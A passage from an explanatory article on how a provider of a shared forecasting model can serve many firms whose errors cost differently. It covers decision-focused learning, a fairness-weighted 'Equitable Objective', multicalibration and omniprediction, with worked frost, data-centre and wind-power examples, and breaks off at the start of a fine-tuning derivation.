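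Two growers in the same valley could therefore be right to choose different models. An overall score averages errors across all temperatures, but each grower is affected mainly by errors near the temperature that damages their crop. Raeth and Ludwig doubt that a general warm or cold bias in either model explains the result. They found no such bias at the forecast ranges where the models differed most, and the models still differed in how well they predicted costs when both kinds of mistake were equally expensive.

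In the heat task, which has the same structure, a health agency decides whether to take protective measures at thresholds from 30°C to 38°C. Forecasting ten days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen lowered costs by up to 9% at high thresholds. It also predicted those costs better, and its advantage was larger around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

The two models led to similar costs for a wind power operator, though ArchesWeatherGen's were slightly lower. The operator promises to deliver some fraction of its maximum output and pays a penalty if it falls short. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the choice of model mattered less for wind power because the operator's decision depends on the full range of wind speeds, much as a general score does. If so, a standard ranking of models may be a reasonable guide for a wind farm but a poor one for an orchard.

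The percentages for frost and heat are the largest differences among many combinations of threshold and cost, and they come from a single year. The frost results are for forecasts made 15 days ahead, but a grower can usually wait until much nearer the night to switch on heaters or cover plants. Raeth and Ludwig also checked the two models against different weather records (ECMWF's operational analysis for the physics-based model and ERA5 for ArchesWeatherGen), which could explain part of the difference. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking can change with the decision, but it does not show how much a real grower would save by switching models.

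The frost task also used the temperature at midnight UTC, although the coldest part of the night usually comes around dawn. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) describes this wider problem. Most AI weather models predict the atmosphere at fixed moments, often six hours apart, but many users need a daily minimum or the strongest gust. The lowest of a few snapshots can never be below the true minimum and is often above it. Suppose a model correctly predicts 2°C at 2 a.m. and 4°C at 8 a.m., but the temperature drops to −1°C in between. A fruit grower who relies on these predictions loses the blossom, while a firm that only needs the temperature at 8 a.m. loses nothing.

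Rauba and colleagues, most of them at the forecasting company Salient, trained their own model to predict daily extremes directly. That helps users whose needs the provider has foreseen, but providers rarely know what their users' decisions cost. Raeth and Ludwig made up their cost functions because they could not find any for weather-related decisions, and note that real ones may be commercially or politically sensitive. The thresholds on Richardson's list are an exception, but they cover only a few trades.

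## Training the shared model to even out firms' losses

A provider that did know what its users' decisions cost could train the shared model to lower those costs directly, instead of its prediction error. Researchers call this *decision-focused learning*. Most of this research assumes a single decision-maker. With many, the provider has to combine their regrets into one number, and in a simple total, small savings for most firms can offset a large loss for one.

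Liu and colleagues combine the regrets with a formula they call the Equitable Objective. The provider looks for the model weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bar R_m(\theta)^{\,q+1}, \qquad q \ge 0,$$

where $M$ is the number of firms and $\bar R_m$ is firm $m$'s average regret over its training examples. At $q = 0$ this is just total regret. Suppose model A leaves two firms with average regrets of 1 and 9, while model B leaves them with 5 and 6. Model A has the lower total, 10 against 11. At $q = 1$ the sums become $1 + 81 = 82$ and $25 + 36 = 61$, so the provider would choose model B.

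Training weights a small cut in a firm's regret in proportion to $\bar R_m^{\,q}$. A firm with nine times another's regret gets nine times the weight at $q = 1$ and 81 times at $q = 2$. As $q$ grows without limit, only the largest regret matters. The power applies to a firm's average regret, not each day's regret, so an orchard that loses everything on one night and nothing on the others can still appear well served because its average is low.

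### From sharing bandwidth to sharing a model

The idea comes from α-fairness, a rule for dividing a scarce resource. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, used it to design rules for how fast computers should send data over a crowded network. If user $i$ receives $x_i$, the network maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

with $\ln x_i$ in place of the fraction when $\alpha = 1$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much equality matters. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who apply the rule to groups of cooperating AI agents, summarise the main cases. Near $\alpha = 0$ only the total counts, and as $\alpha$ tends to infinity only the user with the least counts. At $\alpha = 1$ the result is "proportional fairness", under which a transfer is worthwhile if the recipient gains more in percentage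 terms than the giver loses.

In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) adapted the rule to federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. They replaced the benefit $x_i$ with the model's error on each device, raised it to the power $q + 1$, and minimised the sum. Algebraically, this is the same formula with $\alpha = -q$, so arguments for a particular $\alpha$ do not carry over to a particular $q$. Liu and colleagues then replaced each device's error with each firm's regret.

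In Li and colleagues' experiments, the weighting made the model's accuracy more even. On data from a network of sensors that classify vehicles, increasing $q$ from 0 to 5 raised accuracy on the worst-served tenth of devices from 43% to 70%. Accuracy on the best-served tenth fell from 96% to 94%, and the average barely changed. Across four datasets, the variance in accuracy fell by 45% on average.

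### How the provider trains on decisions

If a firm's cost changes smoothly with its action, and its action changes smoothly with the forecast, the provider can use the chain rule to work backwards from the sum of regrets to each firm's action, then to the forecast, and finally to the model's weights. This fails when the action is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to charge a car in a given hour. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the choice the same and only occasionally flips it, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the provider can't use it to work out which way to adjust the weights.

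For such cases Liu and colleagues use a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only the costs that result from each forecast. The model produces a probability distribution over forecasts, $\sigma_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$. For each batch of examples, the provider draws forecasts from this distribution, works out what every firm would do with them, and computes the firms' regrets and the objective $\mathcal{L}$ for that batch. It then estimates the slope as

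$$\Big[\sum_{m,i} \nabla_\theta \log \sigma_\theta(\hat y_{m,i} \mid x_{m,i})\Big] \cdot \mathcal{L}$$

and adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. Over many batches, forecasts that lead to costly decisions become less likely. Once training is over, the model always gives its most probable forecast. Because every forecast in a batch shares the same $\mathcal{L}$, whether it helped or not, these estimates tend to be noisy.

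### What the theorems prove

Liu and colleagues prove two results about how evenly regret falls. According to one of them, the variance of the firms' regrets is smaller at $q = 1$ than at $q = 0$. The proof is short. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bar R_m^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bar R_m\Big)^2.$$

The variance of the firms' losses is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Training at $q = 1$ minimizes the mean of the squares, while training at $q = 0$ minimizes the mean. Moving from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$ therefore cannot increase the mean of the squares or reduce the amount subtracted, so the variance either falls or stays the same. This assumes that training finds the best possible weights, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

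The other theorem covers small increases from any value of $q$ and measures evenness by entropy. Each firm's share, $p_m$, is its regret raised to the power $q + 1$, divided by the sum of these powers across all firms. The entropy, $-\sum_m p_m \log p_m$, is highest when all shares are equal, and the theorem shows that its slope is never negative as $q$ starts to rise. The proof requires each firm's regret to be twice differentiable in the weights and to curve upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions, and yes-or-no decisions never do. For two firms, Liu and colleagues extend the result to larger increases in $q$.

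Variance can change when entropy does not. If every firm's regret halves, the variance falls by three-quarters, but the entropy stays the same because each firm's share of the total is unchanged. The experiments report variance, not entropy.

### Fifty data centres

The main experiment uses the 50 simulated data centres mentioned earlier. Their shared model is an LSTM, a small neural network for sequences, which predicts the carbon intensity of electricity one step ahead from the previous 12 steps. Liu and colleagues used workloads from Microsoft's Azure cloud and American records of the fuels burned for electricity. They trained the model on 67% of the data and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained a "plain" model on squared error alone.

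The researchers compared three settings. In the first, the data centres had similar workloads and the weight on delay, $\lambda$, ranged from 2 to 100. In the second, $\lambda$ was 2 for everyone, but the researchers added random noise to the workloads of 20 data centres. In the third, they varied both. The percentile gap below is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of regret across data centres. The ratio of this gap to the mean is not in the paper, but is calculated from the two columns before it.

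| Setting | Training | Variance | Mean regret | Percentile gap | Gap ÷ mean | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar workloads, different $\lambda$ | Plain | 0.0085 | 0.2732 | 0.2897 | 1.06 | 4.2054 |
| | $q+1 = 1$ | 0.0029 | 0.1591 | 0.1687 | 1.06 | 4.6308 |
| | $q+1 = 1.1$ | 0.0003 | 0.0544 | 0.0576 | 1.06 | 4.2465 |
| | $q+1 = 1.5$ | 0.0002 | 0.0465 | 0.0493 | 1.06 | 4.2194 |
| Different workloads, same $\lambda$ | Plain | 0.0009 | 0.0988 | 0.0879 | 0.89 | 4.2013 |
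| | $q+1 = 1$ | 0.0008 | 0.0909 | 0.0809 | 0.89 | 5.0991 |
| | $q+1 = 3$ | 0.0001 | 0.0345 | 0.0306 | 0.89 | 4.4338 |
| | $q+1 = 20$ | 0.0000171 | 0.0136 | 0.0121 | 0.89 | 4.2028 |
| Different workloads, different $\lambda$ | Plain | 0.0602 | 0.4779 | 0.7717 | 1.61 | 4.2013 |
| | $q+1 = 1$ | 0.0181 | 0.2619 | 0.4229 | 1.61 | 4.6607 |
| | $q+1 = 3$ | 0.0068 | 0.1603 | 0.2588 | 1.61 | 4.4182 |
| | $q+1 = 10$ | 0.0055 | 0.1444 | 0.2331 | 1.61 | 4.3819 |

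The variance, the mean and the gap all fall as $q$ rises. In the last setting the gap shrinks from 0.77 to 0.23, and the squared error is only 4% higher than the plain model's. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method gives a fairer distribution of costs.

### Did the losses become more equal?

Losses did not become more even in relative terms. Within each setting, the gap divided by the mean is nearly the same with or without the Equitable Objective. The variance shows the same pattern. In the last setting, mean regret fell by a factor of 3.31 between the plain model and $q + 1 = 10$. If every data centre's regret had fallen by that factor, the variance would have fallen by a factor of $3.31^2$, or about 10.95, which matches the actual fall.

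A measure that ignores scale makes the same point. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed an index that equals 1 when everyone has the same amount and does not depend on the units:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Applied to the regrets in the last setting, it is 0.79 in all four rows.

The regret formula derived earlier predicts this, because only the factor $\sqrt{\lambda w}$ differs between data centres. If all 50 use the same forecast, a better forecast shrinks every regret in the same proportion. With equal workloads and $\lambda = 2, 4, \dots, 100$, the formula gives a ratio of percentile gap to mean of 1.055, close to the 1.06 in the experiment.

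It also follows that $q$ should make no difference here. Write each data centre's average regret as $s_m\,g(\theta)$, where $s_m$ depends only on the data centre and $g$ only on the forecasts. The Equitable Objective is then

$$g(\theta)^{q+1} \sum_m s_m^{\,q+1},$$

and whatever $q$ is, the provider minimises it by making $g$ as small as possible. Real workloads change from hour to hour, so the split into two factors is exact only if forecast errors are unrelated to workloads or the workloads rise and fall together. The steady ratios suggest that it was a good approximation.

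The data centres still gained a lot. In the last setting, each one's regret fell by roughly 70%, and those with the most to lose had the largest absolute reductions. Decision-focused learning is a more plausible reason for this than the fairness weighting because, unlike training on squared error, it accounts for the extra loss from underestimating carbon intensity. The weighting can redistribute losses only when different errors harm different firms, as different errors affected different devices in Li and colleagues' experiments.

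### Why does mean regret keep falling?

At $q = 0$ the provider minimises total regret, so no other value of $q$ should produce a lower mean regret, at least on the training data. Yet in all three settings the mean falls as $q$ rises, by 85% where $\lambda$ is the same for everyone. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains this, and the proof about variance relies on $q = 0$ giving the lowest mean.

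The fairness weighting is too weak to explain the two-thirds fall in mean regret. With similar workloads, the data centre with $\lambda = 100$ has about seven times the regret of the one with $\lambda = 2$. Moving from $q + 1 = 1$ to $1.1$ therefore multiplies its relative weight by $7^{0.1}$, an increase of about a fifth.

Poor training at $q = 0$ seems a more likely cause. In every setting, the model trained at $q = 0$ had higher squared error and higher regret than those trained at larger $q$. Li and colleagues show that the right step size in training changes with $q$, but Liu and colleagues give one initial learning rate, 0.05, for the whole data-centre experiment. Their optimiser, Adam, adapts its steps, which should correct some of this. The figures also come from test data, on which a model that fits its training data less closely can do better. Chance could play a part too, because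 the table doesn't show how much results varied over repeated runs. A fair test of the weighting would need a $q = 0$ model trained as well as the others.

### Electric cars and firms with different goals

In another experiment, 70 electric cars share a forecast that adds up the carbon emissions, water use and price of electricity in each of the next 12 time slots. Each car must reach a required charge level and charges at a constant rate, so its schedule is a yes-or-no decision for each slot. The shared model is a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Liu and colleagues took charging records mainly from a site at the California Institute of Technology and used a national travel survey to estimate when cars are parked at home.

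Here the drivers' interests can conflict. Only the ranking of the slots matters, so no driver loses anything if the forecast is 20% too high for every slot. But suppose the forecast costs of three slots are 3, 4 and 5, and the true costs are 4, 3 and 5. A car that needs one slot charges in the first and pays 4 instead of 3, while a car that needs two slots uses the first two either way and loses nothing.

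Liu and colleagues report that the Equitable Objective lowered both the variance and the percentile gap, more so at higher $q$. They plot these results and tabulate only the squared error, which was at most about 1.4% above the plain model's. When they mixed squared error into the objective, accuracy moved slightly closer to the plain model's, but the cars' losses became less even.

The appendix describes a tougher test, in which a data centre, an electric car and a charging iPhone all use one carbon forecast. Going from the plain model to $q + 1 = 1.1$ cut mean regret from 7.24 to 6.14 and the percentile gap from 9.45 to 8.39, but raised squared error by about a third. Relative to the mean, inequality grew slightly, with the gap rising from 1.31 to 1.37 times mean regret. The evidence is weak because there are only three users, but this is the only tabulated case in which users have different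 kinds of goal.

### Fairness towards the people a firm serves

All these regrets are those of firms or car owners, and they leave out the people a firm makes decisions about. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, study a single decision-maker that divides a limited resource among groups of people. A model predicts how much each person would benefit from one unit, and the decision-maker uses these predictions to choose the allocation with the best α-fairness score. Regret here is how much lower that score turns out to be because the predictions were wrong.

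Fair Decision-Focused Learning trains the predictor to reduce squared error, the gap in squared error between groups, and regret at the same time. The simplest version adds the three with fixed weights. Other versions rebalance them at each training step, for example by removing the part of one objective's gradient that would make another objective worse.

One test used records of 48,784 American patients, 11.4% of them Black. Wang and Chen used the number of chronic illnesses and the medical costs that care could avoid to construct each patient's benefit. They then trained predictors of different sizes and set $\alpha = 2$. With this setting, if two patients cost the same to treat and one is predicted to benefit a quarter as much per unit of care, that patient receives twice as many units.

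| Predictor | Regret, trained on accuracy alone | Lowest regret with decision-focused training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.193 | 0.130 | 32.6% |
| Small neural network | 0.155 | 0.129 | 16.8% |
| Larger neural network | 0.139 | 0.129 | 7.2% |

The advantage shrinks as the predictor improves. For the small network it is also uncertain, because the results of accuracy-only training varied widely between runs. With the linear predictor, training on regret alone gave a regret of 0.229, worse than accuracy-only training. With the larger network it matched the lowest regret, but more than doubled the squared error and more than tripled the gap between Black and other patients. Adding either this gap or the squared error to the objective removed most of the gap without raising regret, and both worked equally well.

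At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the advantage in regret disappeared, and some of the decision-focused methods did worse than training on accuracy alone. Wang and Chen attribute this to the allocation responding only weakly to prediction errors at these values. This is clearest in their formulas at $\alpha = 1$, where the best policy spends the same amount on every patient whatever the predictions are, so prediction errors cause no regret.

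In a second test, with three resources and synthetic data, the improvements in regret were no larger than the variation between runs. Training on the group gap was more useful there, particularly when the groups differed a lot. The researchers constructed the benefits used in both tests, so neither shows how actual patients would fare.

For a shared model, the effect of the predictor's size may matter most. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small, and their gains could shrink in the same way in a large model that already predicts well. Wang and Chen cite theoretical work that points in this direction. It finds that training for accuracy first leads to less regret than training on decisions when there is enough data and the model can represent the true relationship.

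### Whether equal losses are the right aim

The Equitable Objective never favours a model that makes some firms worse off and none better off, because any increase in regret raises the sum. The variance used to judge it has no such safeguard, since it is zero even if every firm loses 9. Jain, Chiu and Hawe's index has a similar flaw when applied to losses, because it improves if every firm loses the same extra amount. A provider that picked $q$ using only measures of spread could end up with a worse model for everybody.

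Even a sensible $q$ can favor a model that increases the total loss. In the example at the start of this section, moving from model A to model B raises one firm's loss by 4 and lowers the other's by 3. A public forecasting service might accept that, particularly if a loss of 9 would force the second firm to close. A commercial provider could instead keep model A and offer the second firm a discount, which would leave the provider and the two firms with more money in total.

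Under this objective, the firm with the largest regret also counts as the worst off, but it may simply be the largest firm. If a large data centre has twice the regret of a small one, as in the earlier comparison, a small cut in its regret counts 512 times as much as the same cut for the small one at $q + 1 = 10$. Dividing each firm's regret by its normal costs would help, and Liu and colleagues note that the provider can give firms different weights. Neither adjustment settles whether a firm should get priority because it has chosen to care more about delay.

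There is no accepted principle for choosing $q$. For α-fairness, the best-known argument supports $\alpha = 1$ and comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) points out that Nash's proof depends on the strong assumption that the sizes of different parties' gains cannot be compared. The Equitable Objective does compare the sizes of different firms' losses. Li and colleagues treat $q$ as a practical choice, to be made by training several models with different values and picking one based on its results.

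### What the provider would have to know

To compare losses, the provider needs every firm's cost function in common units. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) notes that under α-fairness, scaling all resources by one factor scales the best allocation by the same factor. Changing the units for every firm is therefore harmless, but if one firm reported its regret in pence while the others used pounds, its regret would look 100 times larger than it is.

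Liu and colleagues say their method is limited by its need for firms' cost functions, because collecting them could threaten privacy and security. They suggest that a provider without them could simulate firms by assuming that each one minimises some plausible cost. The resulting model would be fair to real firms only as far as those assumptions hold.

Firms that do report their costs have a reason to exaggerate them. Liu and colleagues mention malicious reporting as a problem for future work. In their formula, a larger $q$ gives the worst-off firm more protection, but it also increases what any firm can gain by exaggerating. A firm that doubles its reported regret multiplies its term in the sum by $2^{q+1}$, which is 2 at $q = 0$, 8 at $q = 2$ and 1,024 at $q = 9$.

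## Predictions that serve many objectives without knowing them

A provider may not need to know what errors cost its users. If frost follows 30% of the time when the model forecasts a 30% risk, each grower can decide whether to act by comparing that risk with its own threshold. Firms don't have to report their cost functions, so they can't gain by exaggerating their losses, as they could under the Equitable Objective.

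Forecasts with this property are *calibrated*. If $p(x)$ is the forecast for case $x$, and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, calibration requires that for every forecast value $v$,

$$\Pr[\,y = 1 \mid p(x) = v\,] = v.$$

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits for anyone who acts on such forecasts. The first is "no surprises", meaning that average losses match what the forecasts implied. The second is "no regrets", meaning that no other way of turning the same forecasts into actions would have led to lower average losses. Regret, as defined earlier, can still be above zero. For example, if frost comes on 30% of nights, a forecast of 30% every night is calibrated, but it doesn't help a grower tell which nights will bring frost.

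### Right on average, wrong for both groups

Suppose the shared model forecasts a 30% risk of frost for each of 100 valley farms and 100 hillside farms. Frost hits 50 of the valley farms and 10 of the hillside farms, or 30% of all 200, so the forecast is calibrated overall. Each farm would lose 100 in an unprotected frost, so it buys protection if it costs less than 30. The last two columns show how much more a farm pays, on average, than it would if it knew its own group's risk.

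| Cost of protection | Decision at a forecast of 0.3 | Extra cost in the valley (risk 0.5) | Extra cost on the hillside (risk 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Protect | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Protect | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | Do not protect | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | Do not protect | 0 | 0 |

When protection costs 20, the forecast leads the hillside farms to buy protection they would be better off without. When it costs 40, the forecast leads the valley farms to mistakenly go unprotected against a one-in-two risk. A provider that checked only overall calibration would miss both problems.

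*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. A provider can add it to a finished model without retraining. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes the standard procedure. For every combination of a group and a forecast value, the provider multiplies the share of cases in that combination by the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. It replaces the forecast in the combination with the largest result with the observed frequency, then checks every combination again, because correcting one group can worsen calibration in an overlapping group. The procedure stops when the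 remaining error in every group is below a set tolerance.

In the example, each group makes up half of the cases and has a gap of 0.2, so each combination scores $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. After two corrections, the model forecasts 0.5 in the valley and 0.1 on the hillside, and every farm in the table makes the right choice. The mean squared error falls by the sum of the two scores, from 0.21 to 0.17, so protecting the groups does not reduce accuracy here. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this holds generally, but that it requires a more complex predictor.

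### Calibration for decisions

A model that tells many skin diseases apart outputs a list of probabilities, one for each disease. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of diseases, so no provider could collect enough cases to check them all. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a company that supplies one such model to many healthcare providers, which have different treatments and different costs. They propose *decision calibration*, which ignores errors that could not affect anyone's decision. The company first chooses a family of loss functions. Then, for every loss $\ell$ in the family and every decision rule $\delta$ that would be optimal for some loss in the family, it ensures that

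$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y, \delta(p(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, \delta(p(x)))\big].$$

On the left, $\hat y$ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, so a clinic can calculate this side before it knows what happened to its patients. The right side is the clinic's actual loss. When the two are equal, the clinic knows its average loss in advance and cannot reduce it by using a decision rule designed for another loss in the family. The method needs a manageable amount of data if users choose among a limited number of actions. In tests on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, it improved decisions more than existing recalibration methods did. Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee holds for patients on average, not for each individual patient.

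Forecasts that are almost calibrated can be useless to some users. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, imagine a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50.01% on half of all days, which all stay dry, and at 49.99% on the other half, which are all wet. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make them calibrated, so some measures of calibration error are close to zero. But anyone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will be wrong every day. Hartline and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to the forecasts limits the damage. The umbrella carrier would then be right about half the time, as often as someone who knew only that half of all days are wet.

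One alternative is to measure miscalibration by the most that any user could lose by trusting the forecasts, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) sets out. However, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate this worst loss in general. The task becomes feasible if the auditor considers only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order.

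### One predictor for a whole family of losses

A firm might still do better with a different model. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, therefore introduced a standard that compares the shared predictor with other models. Choose a family of losses $\mathcal{L}$ and a benchmark class of models $\mathcal{H}$. The predictor $p$ is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss $\ell$ in $\mathcal{L}$,

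$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y)\big] \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big] + \varepsilon.$$

Each firm post-processes the forecast with its own function $k_\ell$, which gives the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were the true probability, so the firm needs no data to apply it. A grower, for example, compares the forecast with $C/L$. The minimum on the right is taken separately for each loss, so the best model can differ from firm to firm. Every firm therefore does nearly as well as if the provider had trained the best model in the class for it.

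Ordinary training cannot produce predictions that serve many objectives, because a model trained on one loss discards information that users with another loss need. In the monsoon example, training on squared error gave 2 June and training on absolute error gave 1 June. A user could work out both dates from a forecast of "90% for 1 June, 10% for 11 June", but could not work out either date from the other.

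The link from multicalibration to omniprediction is simple for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a rival model $h$ advises some farms to buy frost protection and others not to, and the shared forecasts are calibrated within each of these two groups. Among farms that $h$ advises to buy protection and whose forecast is 0.3, frost hits 30%. The cheapest action for a 30% risk therefore costs these farms no more than following $h$'s advice. The same is true for every other combination of forecast and advice, so relying on the forecasts costs no more overall than relying on $h$, whatever a farm's costs are.

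Gopalan and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses (those whose graph never bends downwards), using a less demanding form of multicalibration. They also give counterexamples showing that the result can fail for losses that are not convex, or if the benchmark includes models made by applying a cut-off to those in $\mathcal{H}$.

### What the guarantees cost

Omniprediction used to need far more data than training for a single loss. With one earlier method, the number of examples grew as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ took about 1,000 times as many, compared with four times as many for a single loss. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) almost matched the single-loss rate for a very broad family of losses by avoiding full calibration, though only for yes-or-no outcomes. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction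 for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) then proved that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, so a provider that uses multicalibration to achieve omniprediction needs more data than necessary. Methods based on multicalibration also did worse in the paper's comparison on sales forecasts.

The predictors that Okoroafor and colleagues construct are randomised, so two identical applicants could get different scores. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show why a provider cannot simply fix the random choices in advance. Take two equally common farms, one that never has frost and one that always does. A predictor gives the first farm a 1/3 chance of frost two times out of three and a 2/3 chance otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. Frost follows a third of the 1/3 forecasts and two-thirds of the 2/3 forecasts,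 so the predictor is calibrated. If the provider fixes one of these two values for each farm, the predictor is no longer calibrated.

Noarov and Roth solve this by using repeated observations to narrow the range of forecasts the predictor may give in each case. Their predictors are deterministic and need the least data possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many examples for omniprediction and eight times as many for multicalibration, for which earlier deterministic methods needed 64 times as many.

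Noarov and Roth's result also covers *panprediction*, which extends omniprediction to any combination of a loss and a subgroup. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues introduced it in *Panprediction* (2025), with the example of doctors and actuaries who use the same medical forecasts for different patients. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a provider can protect a great many of them. But people who are rare in the provider's data are worse off under this approach too, because the guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up a share $P_g$ of the data, the permitted error is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{P_g}$, which is $2\varepsilon$ for a quarter of the data and $10\varepsilon$ for 1%. At the best rate, giving the 1% group the same guarantee as the whole population would take 100 times as much data.

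### Weak benchmarks and missing groups

An omnipredictor is guaranteed only to do as well as the models in its benchmark class. If that class contains only models that give every farm the same forecast, a forecast of 30% everywhere passes the test in the frost example, and the misled farms are no better off. The provider can't easily fix this by including every possible model, because Gibbs and Tibshirani show that matching them all is comparable to learning the true probabilities. With ten inputs and no strong assumptions about how they affect the outcome, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data. A firm that trains a richer model on its own records may therefore beat an omnipredictor, since the guarantee doesn't cover models outside the benchmark class.

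The provider must also choose the groups, and predictions that look calibrated for a whole group can be wrong for parts of it. Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, had answered test questions correctly. They first calibrated these predictions by topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted 70–80% chance of being right, the average prediction was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These figures are rough because the more accurate group had only 53 answers. Still, a firm whose customers ask mostly ambiguous questions could get far more wrong answers than predicted.

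Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, say in *MCGrad* that staff who run such systems often struggle to specify which groups to check. Their method needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It fits decision trees to these features and the current forecast to find where the forecasts are wrong, corrects them, and repeats until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. In live trials, it beat a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. But it cannot find a group that the recorded features do not distinguish, such as the customers of one firm.

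### From probabilities to free text

Most of this theory concerns a single yes-or-no outcome, while language models write text. Calibrating the probability of every possible sentence is impractical, and many different sentences mean the same thing. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) first translate the text into the outcomes that matter for a task. In a rating task, "Very harmful, so five" becomes the number 5. They then recalibrate the probabilities of these outcomes and choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, which improved results across a range of tasks. However, the translation and the labelled examples are specific to the task, so someone has to know what the firm is doing, which removes much of the appeal of a provider that doesn't need to know.

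A language model's own probabilities can also be a poor starting point. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models better at their tasks but leaves them highly overconfident, while training on written examples improves calibration. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared more than 100 languages and found that models such as LLaMA3 were well calibrated only in English. A firm that sends answers to a human whenever the model's confidence is below 80% could therefore catch enough errors for its English-speaking customers but too few for everyone else.

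How a firm uses the predictions can also undo their calibration. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which introduces open-weight models that output probabilities for decisions, cautions that even when individual predictions are calibrated, the system may not be once other software selects among them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of multicalibration or omniprediction on a foundation model that several firms were using. Meta's results come from live systems, but the 27 models in its trials were ensembles of decision trees that served Meta itself. Fedorova and colleagues used a foundation model, but tested it on four benchmarks. Adding groups based on the model's reasoning cut the squared error of their predictions by 4.5–15.0% compared with using topics alone. The main limitation they name is the need for labelled data that represent the intended use. A provider with thousands of customers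 would find such data hard to collect.

### Reliable forecasts, unequal losses

Even perfect multicalibration would not make firms' losses equal. Once the model has learned to forecast a frost probability of 0.5 in the valley and 0.1 on the hillside, a valley farm that can protect itself for 40 a night does so every night. If it knew in advance which nights would be frosty, it would pay only on those, an average of 20 a night, so its regret is 20. A hillside farm with the same protection cost never protects itself and loses an average of 10 a night. With perfect knowledge it would pay an average of 4, so its regret is 6.

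Tomov and colleagues distinguish the loss that recalibration can remove from the loss that it can't, and all the regret here is the second kind. Only better information about individual nights would reduce it, perhaps from a new weather station. If the provider can afford only one station, the valley farms have more to gain from it when protection costs 40. When protection costs 5, both groups buy protection every night, and the hillside farms have more to gain because their regret is 4.5, compared with 2.5 in the valley. The provider would therefore have to find out what protection costs the farms after all to decide where the station would do more good.

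## How a firm fine-tunes the shared model to its own decisions

A firm knows what its own mistakes cost, while the provider would have to ask. The firm can therefore start from the shared model's weights and train them further to lower its own regret. Each round of this *decision-focused fine-tuning* runs from the forecast to the firm's decision, then back through both to update the weights.

Take a wind farm operator that promises to deliver a fraction $a$ of its maximum output. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, give such an operator the cost

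$$K(a, P) = -a + \lambda \max(a - P,\, 0)^2,$$

where $P$ is the output that the wind allows. The first term is the income from the promise, and the second is the penalty for falling short. Let $\lambda = 5$, and suppose the model predicts $\hat P = 0.6$. The firm's optimiser, the software that finds the cheapest action, then promises $\hat P + 1/(2\lambda) = 0.7$, because a small shortfall costs less than it earns. The wind allows only 0.4, so the cost is −0.25. With a correct forecast the operator would have promised 0.5 at a cost of −0.45, so its regret is 0.20.

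The training software now works backwards to the model's weights $\theta$:

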